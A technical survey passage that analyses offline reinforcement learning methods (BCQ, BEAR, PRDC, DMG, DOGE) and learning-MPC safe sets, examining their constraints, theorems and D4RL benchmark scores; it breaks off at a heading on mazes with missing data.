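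To gain speed, some racing controllers give up the guarantee that an allowed plan will always exist. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (2023), for example, uses the hull of only the nearest recorded states from several recent laps. As in HEDGER, this restriction keeps distant data out of the average.

More recent work on nonlinear systems still depends on having an invariant set. *SIT-LMPC* (2026) extends LMPC to general nonlinear systems with random disturbances, but requires a safe set to be robustly invariant already. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that such sets are generally unknown for nonlinear systems, which include most robots, and that all safety guarantees are lost if the computed set is not exactly invariant. Choosing a smaller set for caution does not solve this, because the only safe next state may lie in the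 part left out.

Other successors to LMPC learn the boundary instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes two of them, SAVED and LS3, as predicting how likely the system is to violate a constraint or leave the safe set. Such a predictor can handle a tree if the data contain enough information about it, but it is itself learned from data and can be wrong about unfamiliar states.

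## Support and nearest-neighbour limits: BEAR, PRDC and DMG

A convex hull includes the gaps in the data, where actions can be unsafe. For example, swerving left or right may avoid a tree, but the average of the two can steer the car into it. Instead of using a hull, the offline algorithms BCQ and BEAR set their boundary by how likely the behaviour policy was to take an action, while PRDC and DMG use the action's distance from recorded ones.

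### Extrapolation error and BCQ

Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error as the difference between a policy's values in the real environment and in an environment built from the dataset. In the second environment, an action leads to each next state as often as it did in the dataset, and an action with no record ends the episode with the Q-function's initial value for that action.

Missing actions are only one source of this error. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and the dataset contains it only once, when it led to the state worth 100. Ignoring the discount, the action's value is 100 in the dataset's environment and 10 in reality. No boundary around the recorded actions can remove this error, because the action is one of them. Neural networks add another source of error, because training gives the most weight to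 state-action pairs that are common in the data, which the new policy may rarely visit.

Fujimoto and colleagues assume deterministic transitions in their proof, because a single record of each action is then enough. The extrapolation error is then zero for every reward function if and only if the policy uses only recorded state-action pairs. Such a policy exists if the start state is in the data and the dataset is "coherent", which means that every recorded next state either ends the episode or appears again with a recorded action. LMPC requires complete runs for the same purpose.

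In continuous problems, how closely BCQ stays to the data depends on n, the number of candidate actions it draws from its generative model, and Φ, the largest adjustment it may make to each coordinate of an action. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it imitates the data. With very many candidates and a Φ as wide as the whole action range, it becomes ordinary Q-learning. Between these extremes, the boundary is a small box around each generated action. If the model reproduces the two swerves and nothing between them, a small Φ keeps the car away from the tree.

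In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added heavy noise to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert, while plain imitation and standard deep reinforcement learning did poorly.

### BEAR and the support

Kumar and colleagues considered BCQ too close to imitation. In their experiments, BCQ's returns often tracked those of a policy that copied the data, and it did badly on data from a random policy.

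They attribute the problem to the difference between matching a distribution and staying within its support. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a good action 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. A policy that must match these probabilities will mostly take the bad action, but one that only has to stay within the support can take the good action every time, and the dataset contains examples of its outcome. BEAR aims for this weaker requirement, and its theory counts an action as outside the support if its probability is below a threshold ε.

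The support is unknown, so BEAR substitutes maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares two sets of samples using a kernel, a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the points move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the policy's samples, plus the average similarity within the data's samples, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. BEAR maximises the Q-value subject to an average MMD of at most 0.05.

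With many samples, MMD measures whether two distributions match, but BEAR is meant to avoid requiring a match. Kumar and colleagues therefore use few samples, which makes MMD a poor measure of matching. In their simulations with fewer than about ten samples, a uniform distribution over a Gaussian's range scored slightly closer to the Gaussian than the Gaussian did to itself. A policy can then change the probabilities within the range with little increase in MMD. In the robot tasks, four samples also worked slightly better than ten.

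On a million transitions from partly trained policies, BEAR beat BCQ and TD3, a standard online algorithm, by wide margins. It also did well on random data and matched the expert on expert data. Unconstrained learning often did well on the random data too, which fits the theory, because a random policy leaves no action out of distribution. BEAR's returns sometimes declined over long training runs.

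### The concentrability coefficient

BEAR's guarantee depends on how far the allowed policies can take the agent from the states in the data. For each number of steps k, let c(k) be the largest ratio between the probability of reaching a state after k steps under allowed policies and the probability of that state in the data. If the data visits a state once in a thousand steps and an allowed policy can be there half the time, the ratio is 500. The concentrability coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios,

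C = (1 − γ)² · (1 · c(1) + 2γ · c(2) + 3γ² · c(3) + …).

C is 1 when the data comes from a single policy and only that policy is allowed. If allowed policies can reach a state that the data never visits, C is infinite. An action missing from the data does not necessarily make C infinite, since it may lead back to states the data covers.

Kumar and colleagues bound the expected gap between the learned policy and the best possible one by

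2γ/(1 − γ)² · C · δ + α/(1 − γ),

where δ is the average over the data's states of the largest expected one-step fitting error that an allowed policy can encounter, and α is the one-step loss from excluding the best actions. (The theorem in the main text omits the factor 2, which appears in the proof.) Allowing more actions lowers α but raises C. At a discount of 0.9 the two multipliers are 180 · C and 10.

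The bound takes δ as given. Kumar and colleagues argue that an expressive network should have limited error throughout the support, even at rare actions, but they do not prove this.

A second theorem says that for policies within the support, C is at most

C(β) · (1 + γ(1 − ε)/((1 − γ) · f)),

where C(β) is the coefficient of the behaviour policy itself and f is the lowest probability in the data of any state that the allowed policies can reach. With a discount of 0.9, ε = 0.1 and f = 0.01, this is 811 · C(β). But a probability cannot exceed 1, so none of the ratios can exceed 1/f, and C can never be more than 100. At this discount, the theorem improves on the simple limit only if ε is above about 0.89, when the allowed policies can hardly differ from the behaviour policy. The proof also treats ε as a probability, so it covers discrete actions and not the continuous torques of BEAR's robots.

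Staying within the support therefore keeps C finite, but C can still be large. If a state can be reached only through ten consecutive actions, each of which the behaviour policy takes with probability 0.1, the policy reaches it on average no more than once in ten billion attempts. Li and colleagues' method, DOGE, replaces C with a coefficient that compares Bellman errors instead of visits. They bound this coefficient for an idealised network, even where the policy leaves the support.

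### Two clusters

In theory, a support limit handles the two swerves better than a hull does, because driving straight ahead has probability zero. BEAR's substitute for the support does not reliably do this. Suppose half the recorded actions are −1 and half are +1, and the policy always takes the action a. Take a Gaussian kernel, e^(−d²/(2σ²)) at distance d. When σ is much larger than the distances involved, the kernel is approximately 1 − d²/(2σ²), and the squared MMD works out at approximately

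a²/σ².

This is the squared distance to the average of the recorded actions, divided by σ². The constraint therefore favours a = 0, in the middle of the gap. With σ = 20, the width Kumar and colleagues used for this kernel, the MMD is almost zero at a = 0 and 0.05 at either recorded action, which is exactly the limit. A kernel much narrower than the gap would favour the recorded actions.

BEAR also draws its comparison samples from a model fitted to the data rather than from the data itself. The model is a Gaussian squashed into the allowed range of actions, and BEAR compares actions before the squashing. If the data has two equal clusters of actions, the model's most likely action before squashing is again the one halfway between them.

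*Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in "lineworld", a line of 102 cells. The agent starts at the left end and moves by −1 to +1 per step. It gets a reward of 100 for reaching the last cell and has 105 steps, so it must move right at nearly full speed throughout. When the dataset contained −1 and +1 equally often, BEAR learned to output roughly 0 everywhere and never reached the goal. Ran and colleagues point out that the reward was too sparse for the Q-function to move the policy away from the average action.

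### PRDC: borrowing actions from nearby states

The hardest version of lineworld is a problem for any limit based on one state at a time. The recorded actions are 99% −1 and 1% +1 in odd-numbered states, and all −1 in even-numbered states. A policy confined to the actions recorded in each state can move from state 1 to state 2, but must then turn back.

PRDC, the method of Ran and colleagues, measures the distance to the whole dataset instead. For a state s and action a, it is

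d(s, a) = the minimum of √(β²‖s − ŝ‖² + ‖a − â‖²) over all recorded pairs (ŝ, â),

where the weight β sets how much a difference in state counts. PRDC trains its policy to have a high Q-value and a small d. It takes the Q-learning part from TD3 and finds the nearest pair with a search tree, which makes it faster than CQL despite the search.

In state 2, the action +1 is at distance 2 from the recorded action −1, but only at distance β from the pairs (1, +1) and (3, +1). For any action a in state 2, the nearest recorded pair contains +1 whenever a is greater than β²/4. With β = 1, the penalty pulls actions above 0.25 towards +1 and actions below 0.25 towards −1, so the Q-function only has to move the policy past 0.25. With β = 2 or more, the penalty always pulls towards −1.

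PRDC learned to move right everywhere and reached the goal in all 50 test episodes on each of the four lineworld datasets. TD3+BC, which penalizes departures from the action recorded in the same state, failed on the two datasets where most recorded actions were −1. As β grows, PRDC turns into this kind of imitation.

The hull of state-action pairs would also allow the step, because (2, +1) is halfway between (1, +1) and (3, +1). It would allow the action 0 in state 3 too, because 0 is halfway between −1 and +1. PRDC's penalty pulls that action towards one of the recorded ones, but a high enough Q-value can outweigh the penalty. Ran and colleagues also tried using the average action of the two or four nearest pairs instead of the nearest pair's action. This did not help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because some of the averaged actions were poor.

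Borrowing is safe only if nearby states call for similar actions. Suppose a road has a barrier with a gap in it. A car can safely turn right at the gap but would crash if it turned a metre earlier. The two positions may be very close in the data, and d does not account for the barrier.

Ran and colleagues support PRDC with a theorem. If the policy is within ε of the data in every state, they claim that the learned values of its action and of any action the behaviour policy might take differ by at most

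((K + 2)/β + 1) · L · ε,

where L limits how steeply the Q-function changes and K how quickly the behaviour policy changes from state to state. This cannot hold for a behaviour policy that varies its actions. If the data contained both −1 and +1 in every state, a policy that always chose +1 would have ε = 0, and the bound would force the two actions to have equal values.

The theorem makes sense if the behaviour policy has a single action in each state. A policy close to the data must then be close to that action, so the guarantee covers the case where PRDC borrows almost no actions from other states. A related bound on the final return has the same weakness, since it includes the largest difference between the behaviour policy's action and the optimal one. The evidence for borrowing is therefore experimental. On one Hopper robot dataset, β values of 1, 2 and 5 worked well, 0.1 let the policy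 use actions from unrelated states, and 1,000 was too restrictive.

### DMG: limiting the effect of an error

PRDC controls which actions the policy takes, but their values still enter the backup in full. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a limit on how much of each value enters. Their method, DMG, replaces the usual target with

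r + γ · [λ · (highest Q-value within ε of a recorded action) + (1 − λ) · (highest Q-value at a recorded action)],

evaluated at the next state, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is in-sample learning.

The one-state problem, where Q(a) = w · a and the recorded actions are 0 and 1, shows what the mixing achieves. The highest value at a recorded action is w, and the highest within ε is w(1 + ε), so each backup gives

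new w = γ · (1 + λε) · w.

The estimate shrinks as long as ε is below (1/γ − 1)/λ. At a discount of 0.9, setting λ = 0.25 raises this limit from 0.11 to 0.44. At a discount of 0.99, the same λ gives a limit of only 0.04. If ε is 1, so that action 2 is available again, the estimate still grows, but ten backups multiply it by about 3 instead of 357.

Mao and colleagues say that DMG lowers the discount factor on such errors from γ to λγ as they spread. This holds when an error passes from an unseen action's value to a recorded action's value. Later backups then pass it on at the full γ.

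DMG justifies trusting nearby actions with a theorem about one small training step on a single recorded state-action pair. The step also moves the value of a neighbouring action approximately part of the way towards its own correct target, with an error proportional to the distance between the actions. This requires smoothness and a sufficiently small distance, but the theorem doesn't specify how small. If the values in the whole neighbourhood follow their correct targets, the backups converge, and the resulting policy is at least as good as the best one that uses only recorded actions.

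For the opposite case, where values near the data may be arbitrarily wrong, Mao and colleagues assume that the Q-function changes by at most L per unit of action. The highest value within ε can then exceed the highest recorded value by at most Lε. Each backup adds up to γλLε of overestimation and multiplies the earlier amount by γ, so the total never exceeds

γλLε/(1 − γ).

With a discount of 0.9, λ = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound is 0.225. This requires L to stay fixed throughout training. In the one-state problem, L is w, so if w grows without limit, the bound does too. The theorem shows that overestimation is bounded if the slopes are, but the danger is that the slopes grow without limit. In the experiments, values diverged in several runs when λ was high.

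A final theorem shows that even if the learned values near the data are bad, DMG's policy falls short of the best policy restricted to recorded actions by at most an amount proportional to ε. The theorem assumes that a small change in the action changes the next state's probabilities only slightly. When a car is passing close to a tree, a small change in steering can decide whether it crashes, so the assumption holds only with a constant too large for the bound to be useful.

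In practice, DMG does not enforce ε. Its policy maximises the Q-value with a penalty for giving low probability to recorded actions, especially good ones. The penalty allows actions outside the data and does not measure how far they are from the data. If the policy has a single peak, as a Gaussian does, and the data contain two equally good swerves, the penalty again favours a peak between them. Yao and colleagues do set an explicit distance in SQOG, but they measure it from the hull.

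In the experiments, DMG performed best at moderate values of λ and of the penalty. Weaker limits raised Q-values and eventually caused divergence. Adding DMG to two other in-sample methods, XQL and SQL, raised their totals over nine robot datasets from 725 to 793 and from 748 to 804. With SQL, all of the gain came from datasets without expert runs, and scores fell slightly on the three that included them. Unseen actions therefore helped most where good recorded ones were rare. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that DMG can be too cautious when the function suits the task well enough to generalise over the whole action space, as a correct linear function would.

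### Comparing the scores

Most of these papers test on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table averages the published scores over 12 datasets, one for each combination of three simulated robots and four mixtures of data quality.

| Method | In the PRDC paper (2023) | In the DMG paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| BEAR | 38 | 27 |
| BCQ | 52 | 55 |
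| TD3+BC | 58 | 58 |
| IQL | 60 | 60 |
| DOGE | 64 | – |
| PRDC | 72 | – |
| DMG | – | 72 |

PRDC and DMG have nearly the same average, and both are well ahead of the older methods. On the six AntMaze datasets, PRDC averaged 76 and DMG 73. Neither paper compares the two directly, and comparing scores across papers is risky. For example, BEAR scores 80.9 in one paper and −0.2 in the other on data from a partly trained policy for the Walker2d robot.

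PRDC scored higher than DOGE, which uses a hull-based argument, on 11 of the 12 datasets. The methods differ in tuning as well as geometry, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the boundary either. All these results predate 2025.

### Good coverage of features is not enough

The arguments for all these limits assume that learned values are reliable where the data are plentiful. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that this depends on what counts as plentiful. They describe each state-action pair by d numbers, its features, and make two favourable assumptions: the true Q-function of every policy is linear in the features, and the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression then gives accurate values from a modest amount of data in a one-step problem,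 but they prove that in a problem with H steps, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value even roughly.

With d = 8, each step of the construction has four ordinary states, two actions and one special state. The eight ordinary state-action pairs have the features (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, and appear equally often in the data. The special state has the features (½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the data record no actions taken in it.

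One action leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state, with no reward. By linearity, the special state's value is half the sum of four equal values, or twice the value of that action in an ordinary state. Values therefore double at each step back from the end. With ten steps, the special state at the start is worth 1 if the average reward in ordinary states at the last step is 1/1,024, and 0 if that average is 0.

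The data differ between the two cases only in the last step's rewards, which are +1 or −1 with almost equal chance. Detecting an average of 1/1,024 in such rewards takes about a million samples, and detecting the difference with 20 steps takes about a trillion. The rewards at the special states would immediately show which case holds, but the dataset does not contain them.

The doubling comes from extrapolating a linear function. The special state's features are a combination of recorded ones with four weights of ½. These weights add up to 2, so the special state's features lie outside the convex hull of the recorded features. Without its constant term, HEDGER's ellipsoid test would miss this, because the squares of the four weights add up to 1, which gives the special state the same leverage as every recorded pair. Covering all directions evenly limits leverage, but the weights can still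 add up to as much as √(d/2).

The result therefore shows the limits of only one kind of coverage. The dataset is not coherent in Fujimoto and colleagues' sense, because it records moves into the special states but no actions taken from them. The concentrability coefficient is infinite for the same reason. Wang and colleagues also prove an exponential lower bound for data from a single policy, but under a weaker assumption about which value functions are linear.

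They give two conditions under which least-squares evaluation works. One is that the features the policy encounters at each step resemble those in the data. The bound on the squared error then contains a product of mismatch factors, one for each step. Fifty factors of 1.1 multiply to about 117, and fifty factors of 2 to about 10¹⁵, so the resemblance has to be very close in long tasks.

The other condition, completeness, requires that the backup of any linear function, even a wrong one, also be linear. The construction violates it because the rewards of the special states ensure that only the correct values have a linear backup. Earlier work had shown that when completeness holds and coverage is even, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) notes that existing error bounds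 still depend on coverage and studies how close a learner with linear features can come to the statistical limit.

The special states lie outside the hull of the recorded features, so this lower bound does not show whether evaluation inside the hull is hard or easy. In the four-state example, repeated least-squares fits inflated the error even though every lookup was at a recorded state.

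## DOGE: the claim that deep value functions interpolate well

Wang and colleagues' lower bound depends on states outside the hull of the recorded features, so it doesn't establish how accurate learned values are inside the hull. Li and colleagues claim that, in their experiments, deep Q-functions "approximate well inside the convex hull of training data". Their 2023 ICLR paper also introduced DOGE, an algorithm that lets the policy take unseen actions as long as these stay close enough to the recorded ones. Studies of ordinary neural-network regression had reported since 1992 that networks interpolate well but extrapolate poorly, but offline reinforcement learning had made little use of this finding.

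### A random walk on a line

In the experiment behind the claim, an agent stands on a line that runs from −10 to 10 and moves by −1 to +1 per step, for 50 steps. Moving to the position s′ earns

r = 1 − (s′ − 10)²/400,

which rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end. Li and colleagues built several datasets of 200 transitions each, covering differently shaped regions of the plane of positions and moves. They trained the online algorithm TD3 on each dataset for 10,000 steps, with a discount of 0.9, and compared the learned values with true values from simulated runs. In their plots, the error is mostly low inside the hull of the data and slightly beyond its edge, and higher further out. The details varied with the random seed, but the contrast did not.

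The plots show each action's error minus the lowest error of any action in the same state. Li and colleagues made this subtraction because errors were larger near the goal, where the true values are larger too. If the Q-function overestimates every action in a state by 5, the plot shows zero there. This is a sensible measure for choosing an action, because an equal error on every action does not change their ranking. But a backup passes on the full error, including the subtracted part.

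The task is also unusually easy to interpolate. Away from the ends of the line, each move adds to the position, and the reward is a concave function of the position reached. Rosolia and Borrelli proved that averaging recorded actions is safe under these conditions. A low error inside the hull is therefore unsurprising here, and it is weak evidence that the error would also be low for a robot that can fall over.

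### Synthetic points around robot data

Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test on data from three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, each controlled by a partly trained policy. They created points inside the hull by averaging recorded state-action pairs with random non-negative weights that sum to 1. To create points outside it, they made some weights negative and let the sum differ from 1. They then measured how much the learned Q-value differed between each synthetic point and the nearest recorded pair.

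The largest changes were smaller for the inside points than for most of the outside points, and they grew with distance from the data. However, the method for generating outside points can also produce points inside the hull. With recorded actions −1 and 1, the weights −0.1 and 0.4 break both rules but produce the action 0.5, which is in the hull. Only a membership test such as the linear programme could determine whether a point is in the hull, and Li and colleagues do not mention running one. They also do not compare inside and outside points at equal distances from the data, which would show whether the hull matters apart from distance.

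No true values enter this test. A Q-function that is wrong by 1,000 everywhere would pass it.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 in Li and colleagues' paper is meant to explain these results. It applies in the NTK regime, to networks with a single hidden layer of infinitely many units and with infinitely small training steps. The units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As Bietti and Mairal (2019) explain in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, such a network behaves like a linear function of fixed features:

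Q̂(x) = Φ(x) · β.

Here x is a state-action pair, Q̂ is the learned Q-function, and Φ(x) is an infinite list of fixed features. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the product Φ(x) · Φ(x′), which measures their similarity. Training adjusts only β and finds the β with the smallest norm that fits the targets exactly.

How fast Q̂ can change therefore depends on how fast the features can change. Bietti and Mairal prove that for two inputs x and y at distance d,

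‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ √(min(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · d) + 2d.

The square root comes from hidden units that switch on or off between x and y. Some of the features depend on whether a unit is on, so they jump when it switches. When d is small, the share of units that switch is roughly proportional to d. The squared difference between the feature lists is therefore also roughly proportional to d, and the difference is roughly proportional to √d.

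For inputs of norm 1, the bound is 3 at a distance of 1 and 0.12 at a distance of 0.01, so moving a hundred times closer tightens it only 25-fold. Bietti and Mairal also show that functions with a norm of 1 in this regime can be arbitrarily steep. DMG's bound on overestimation assumes a fixed limit L on the slope of the Q-function, so it does not follow from the NTK regime.

Li and colleagues multiply the bound by a constant C₁ to get their own result. If x is the recorded pair nearest to a query z, and d is the distance between them, then

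|Q̂(z) − Q̂(x)| ≤ C₁ · (√(min(‖z‖, ‖x‖) · d) + 2d).

If z is inside the hull, d cannot exceed B, the largest distance between any two recorded pairs, so the change in Q̂ has a fixed upper limit. Outside the hull, d can grow without limit.

### The norm and the constant

The proof uses the wrong norm. It bounds the dot product of β and the difference between two feature lists by the Euclidean length of that difference times the largest single entry of β. This bound fails even with two features: if β and the difference are both (1, 1), their dot product is 2, but the supposed limit is √2. With n equal entries, the limit is too small by a factor of √n, and an infinitely wide network has infinitely many features.

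The error is easy to fix with the correct inequality from Bietti and Mairal, which uses the Euclidean norm of β instead of its largest entry. If C₁ is an upper bound on that norm, the rest of the theorem still holds.

A more serious problem is that C₁ can be large. Li and colleagues call it a finite constant, but it depends on β, which depends on the targets. Suppose two recorded pairs of norm 1 are 0.01 apart and their targets differ by 1. Their features differ by at most 0.12, so β must have a norm of at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, to fit both. For a query at a distance of 1, the bound is then at least 25. Adding a data point can therefore loosen the bound elsewhere.

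Bootstrapping makes this worse because the targets contain estimates. If every target grows by a factor of 1.8 per backup, as the value did in the one-state problem, β and the bound grow by the same factor. Li and colleagues avoid the issue by treating training as a series of separate regressions with roughly stable targets. C₁ is finite within each regression, but the theorem does not rule out growth from one regression to the next. Assuming a single finite C₁ for the whole of training comes close to assuming that the values do not diverge.

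Bietti and Mairal warn that at finite width, neither the network nor its linear approximation belongs to the class of functions covered by the smoothness result, so both may change more abruptly. DOGE's networks have three layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption differs from practice and leave a more accurate analysis to future work.

### Distance, not membership

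The hull affects the bound only through the upper limit B. Suppose the recorded points are −1 and 0.2. The point −0.4 is inside the hull but 0.6 away from both recorded points, while 0.3 is outside the hull but only 0.1 away from the nearest one. The theorem allows Q̂ to change by at least 1.5 · C₁ between a recorded point and −0.4, but by only 0.34 · C₁ between 0.2 and 0.3.

The limit B is also very loose. It is the width of the whole dataset, so if the data span most of the possible states and actions, B allows nearly as much change inside the hull as anywhere else. Adding data never reduces B, even though it usually brings the nearest recorded pair closer. Li and colleagues say that interpolation generally has the tighter bound only if the data cover a narrow part of a large space, and that the values should also be reasonable just outside the hull.

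### From a small change to a small error

A policy needs values that are accurate, not just values that change slowly. Let Q be the true value function, with z and x as before. The error at z is then

Q̂(z) − Q(z) = [Q̂(z) − Q̂(x)] + [Q̂(x) − Q(x)] + [Q(x) − Q(z)].

The terms in brackets are the change in the network, the error at the data point and the change in the true value. Theorem 1 limits only the change in the network, and the robot test measured only that term.

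The error at the data point can be large even if the network fits its targets exactly, as it does in the NTK regime, because the targets themselves can be wrong. In the one-state problem, the recorded action 1 had an estimated value of about 357 after ten backups, but its true value was zero.

The change in the true value depends on the environment. When a car has to swerve around a tree, driving straight ahead has a cost 90 higher than either recorded swerve, however smooth the network is. If the slope of the true value function is bounded, the change is at most that bound times the distance to the data. That would justify trusting points near the data, but not every point in the hull.

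### The learned distance function

DOGE does not test whether an action is in the hull or search for the nearest recorded pair, which Li and colleagues considered too slow for large datasets. Instead it trains another network, g(s, â), to predict how far an action â is from the recorded ones. For each recorded pair (s, a), it draws 20 random actions from a range three times as wide as the allowed one. The network then learns to output the distance between a and each random action. Because this is ordinary regression, the best possible g is an average:

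g(s, â) = the mean distance from â to the actions recorded in state s.

Li and colleagues prove that this function is convex in â and never smaller than the distance from â to the average recorded action. They also prove that when â is outside the hull of the recorded actions, moving it in the direction in which g falls fastest moves it towards a point in the hull. This is because each recorded action pulls â towards itself with a strength proportional to how often it occurs, and the combined pull points to a weighted average of the recorded actions, which lies in the hull.

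The limit on g is a threshold, G, which by default is the average of g over the recorded pairs. DOGE trains the policy π to maximise the average over recorded states of

β · Q̂(s, π(s)) − λ · (g(s, π(s)) − G).

Here β is a scaling factor (not the weights of the NTK analysis) that keeps the size of the Q-values from dominating the formula. The multiplier λ rises while the policy's average g is above G and falls when it is below. DOGE keeps λ between 1 and 100, so the penalty applies even when the policy satisfies the limit. The limit applies only to the average of g, so the policy can exceed it in some states if it stays below it in others. The rest of the algorithm is TD3, and the unseen actions that the policy chooses enter the backup at full weight.

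### Which actions the threshold permits

For one state with many recorded actions, half of them −1 and half 1, g is 1 everywhere between the two, because moving closer to one means moving the same distance away from the other. Outside that interval, g equals the absolute value of the action. G is also 1, so the permitted set is exactly the hull, which includes the action 0 that steers the car into the tree.

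If 0 is recorded as often as −1 and 1, then g at an action â in the hull is (2 + |â|)/3. This equals 1 at both ends and 2/3 in the middle. G is therefore 8/9, and the permitted actions run from about −0.67 to 0.67, which excludes the recorded actions −1 and 1.

Li and colleagues describe G both as the mean and as the 50% quantile (the median) of g over the data, and the two can differ.

| Recorded actions | Hull | Permitted if G is the mean | Permitted if G is the median |
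|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1, equally often | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| −1, 0 and 1, equally often | −1 to 1 | −0.67 to 0.67 | −1 to 1 |
| −1 (90%) and 1 (10%) | −1 to 1 | −1.16 to −0.8 | only −1 |

BEAR's support constraint was designed for the case in the last row, where the behaviour policy usually takes a bad action and occasionally a good one. DOGE weights each recorded action by how often it occurs, so the common action dominates g. If the rare action 1 is the good one, DOGE rules it out but accepts unseen actions below −1, which are outside the hull.

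With more dimensions, the permitted set can also extend beyond the hull on one side and fall short of it on another. For the four actions of the two-motor machine, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), the mean G is about 2.67. The unseen action (2.1, 2.1) is just outside the hull but passes because its g is about 2.55, while the recorded action (4, 0) fails because its g is about 3.20.

These examples assume many actions in one state. When states are continuous, each usually occurs only once in the data, and the formula for the best g reduces to the distance from the single recorded action. G would then be zero, and DOGE would imitate the data. In practice, DOGE is less strict because a network of limited size can't memorise every state, so it blends actions from similar ones. The global view of the data that Li and colleagues attribute to g therefore comes from the network's imperfect fit,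 not the formula. The exact size of the network seems to matter little. Policies trained with three different sizes of g scored between 98.6 and 101.4 on one Hopper dataset, and differed by no more than about two points on the corresponding data for the other two robots.

### Bounds on the policy's performance

BEAR's guarantee uses a concentrability coefficient, which becomes infinite when an allowed policy can reach something the data never cover. Li and colleagues replace it with a coefficient from earlier work by Xie and others, which compares Bellman errors. The Bellman error of a Q-function at a state-action pair is the difference between its value there and the value a backup would assign. The new coefficient is the mean squared Bellman error on the pairs a policy visits divided by that on the data, for whichever Q-function makes this ratio largest. It can be finite even where the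 data have no coverage, provided that the errors there are not much larger than on the data.

Theorem 2 bounds this coefficient in the NTK regime. Let m be the average of all recorded state-action pairs, d₁ the distance from m to a pair that the policy visits, and d₂ the distance from m to the pair that follows. The coefficient is then at most 1/ε times the mean square of

(1 − γ) · Q̂(m) + R + C₁ · (C₂√d₁ + 2d₁) + (2 − γ) · C₁ · (C₂√d₂ + 2d₂),

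where R is the largest reward, C₂ is a constant that depends on the size of the inputs, and ε is a positive lower limit on the mean squared Bellman error on the data. (The version in the main text leaves out the factor 2 in front of the distances, which appears in the proof.) Li and colleagues argue that DOGE keeps the distances small and therefore the coefficient too.

A better fit to the data makes ε smaller and the bound weaker. Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that ε is above zero, because real networks never fit perfectly. But the coefficient is defined over every Q-function that the network can represent, and a network wide enough to fit any finite set of values can have zero Bellman error on the data. In the one-state problem, with a discount of 0.9 and a policy that takes action 2, the values Q̂(0) = 0, Q̂(1) = 9 and Q̂(2) = 10 satisfy the backup exactly at both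 recorded actions, but the value of action 1 is wrong by 9.

The distances do not clearly distinguish DOGE from its rivals either. The analysis assumes that states and actions are bounded, so d₁ and d₂ are finite for every policy. Li and colleagues accept that BEAR can also have a finite coefficient. DOGE's constraint reduces only the action part of d₁ and d₂, which also include the distance between states.

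Theorem 3 turns the coefficient into a limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one:

2γ/(1 − γ)² · L · δ + α/(1 − γ).

This bound has the same form as BEAR's, including the loss α from excluding the best actions. L replaces the concentrability coefficient and is the square root of a weighted average of the new coefficient's bounds after 1, 2, 3 and more steps. The term δ is the largest Bellman error on the data in any round of training.

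Substituting Theorem 2 into Theorem 3 gives a bound that is too high to be useful. Even if every distance is zero, Theorem 2's bound is at least R²/ε, so L is at least R/√ε. The proof of Theorem 3 treats δ² as the same kind of error that ε bounds from below, so δ is at least √ε. The product of L and δ is therefore at least R. At a discount of 0.9, this makes the combined bound at least 180R, but with rewards between 0 and R, no policy can fall short of another by more than 10R. At 0.99, the discount DOGE used for its robots, the bound is at least 19,800R and the largest possible shortfall is 100R.

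Li and colleagues also conclude that α is no larger for DOGE than for BEAR, reasoning that DOGE allows every policy BEAR allows and more. The example with the rare good action contradicts this, because BEAR's support includes that action but DOGE's threshold excludes it.

### Benchmark scores

The stronger case for DOGE comes from its results on D4RL. Li and colleagues trained it with five random seeds on 12 locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets. The table gives total scores with the spreads they report.

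| Method | Locomotion (12 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 698.5 ± 49.0 | 145.9 ± 21.9 |
| IQL | 717.4 ± 55.9 | 389.0 ± 26.5 |
| CQL | 726.1 ± 31.7 | 297.7 ± 49.0 |
| DOGE | 768.6 ± 55.4 | 403.3 ± 40.9 |

The individual locomotion scores printed for CQL add up to 735.1, not 726.1, which reduces DOGE's lead from 42.5 to 33.5. All of that lead comes from one dataset, Hopper data from a partly trained policy, where DOGE scored 98.6 and CQL 58.5. Over the other 11 datasets combined, CQL was slightly ahead.

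On AntMaze, DOGE beat IQL on four datasets and lost on two. Its total score was 14.3 higher, but that lead could be chance. The spread of 40.9 reported for DOGE's total is the sum of the standard deviations on the individual datasets. If results vary independently across datasets, the standard error of the difference in totals is about 9.5. DOGE's improvement over TD3+BC is much clearer. TD3+BC, which differs from DOGE mainly in its penalty, scored zero on all four of the larger mazes.

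Li and colleagues made the same comparison on HalfCheetah data from a random policy, to which they added 1% to 20% of much better data. DOGE gained more from the additions than TD3+BC, and its training was steadier. A small share of good data can therefore help DOGE even though g gives more weight to common actions. Random actions are spread over the whole range, which makes G larger than in the example with one dominant action.

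Li and colleagues chose the scaling parameter α (unrelated to the α of Theorem 3) from five candidates, with different values for different groups of datasets. Such tuning normally requires trying out the policies, which an offline learner cannot do. However, performance changed little when they moved α by 2.5 in either direction.

### Mazes with missing data

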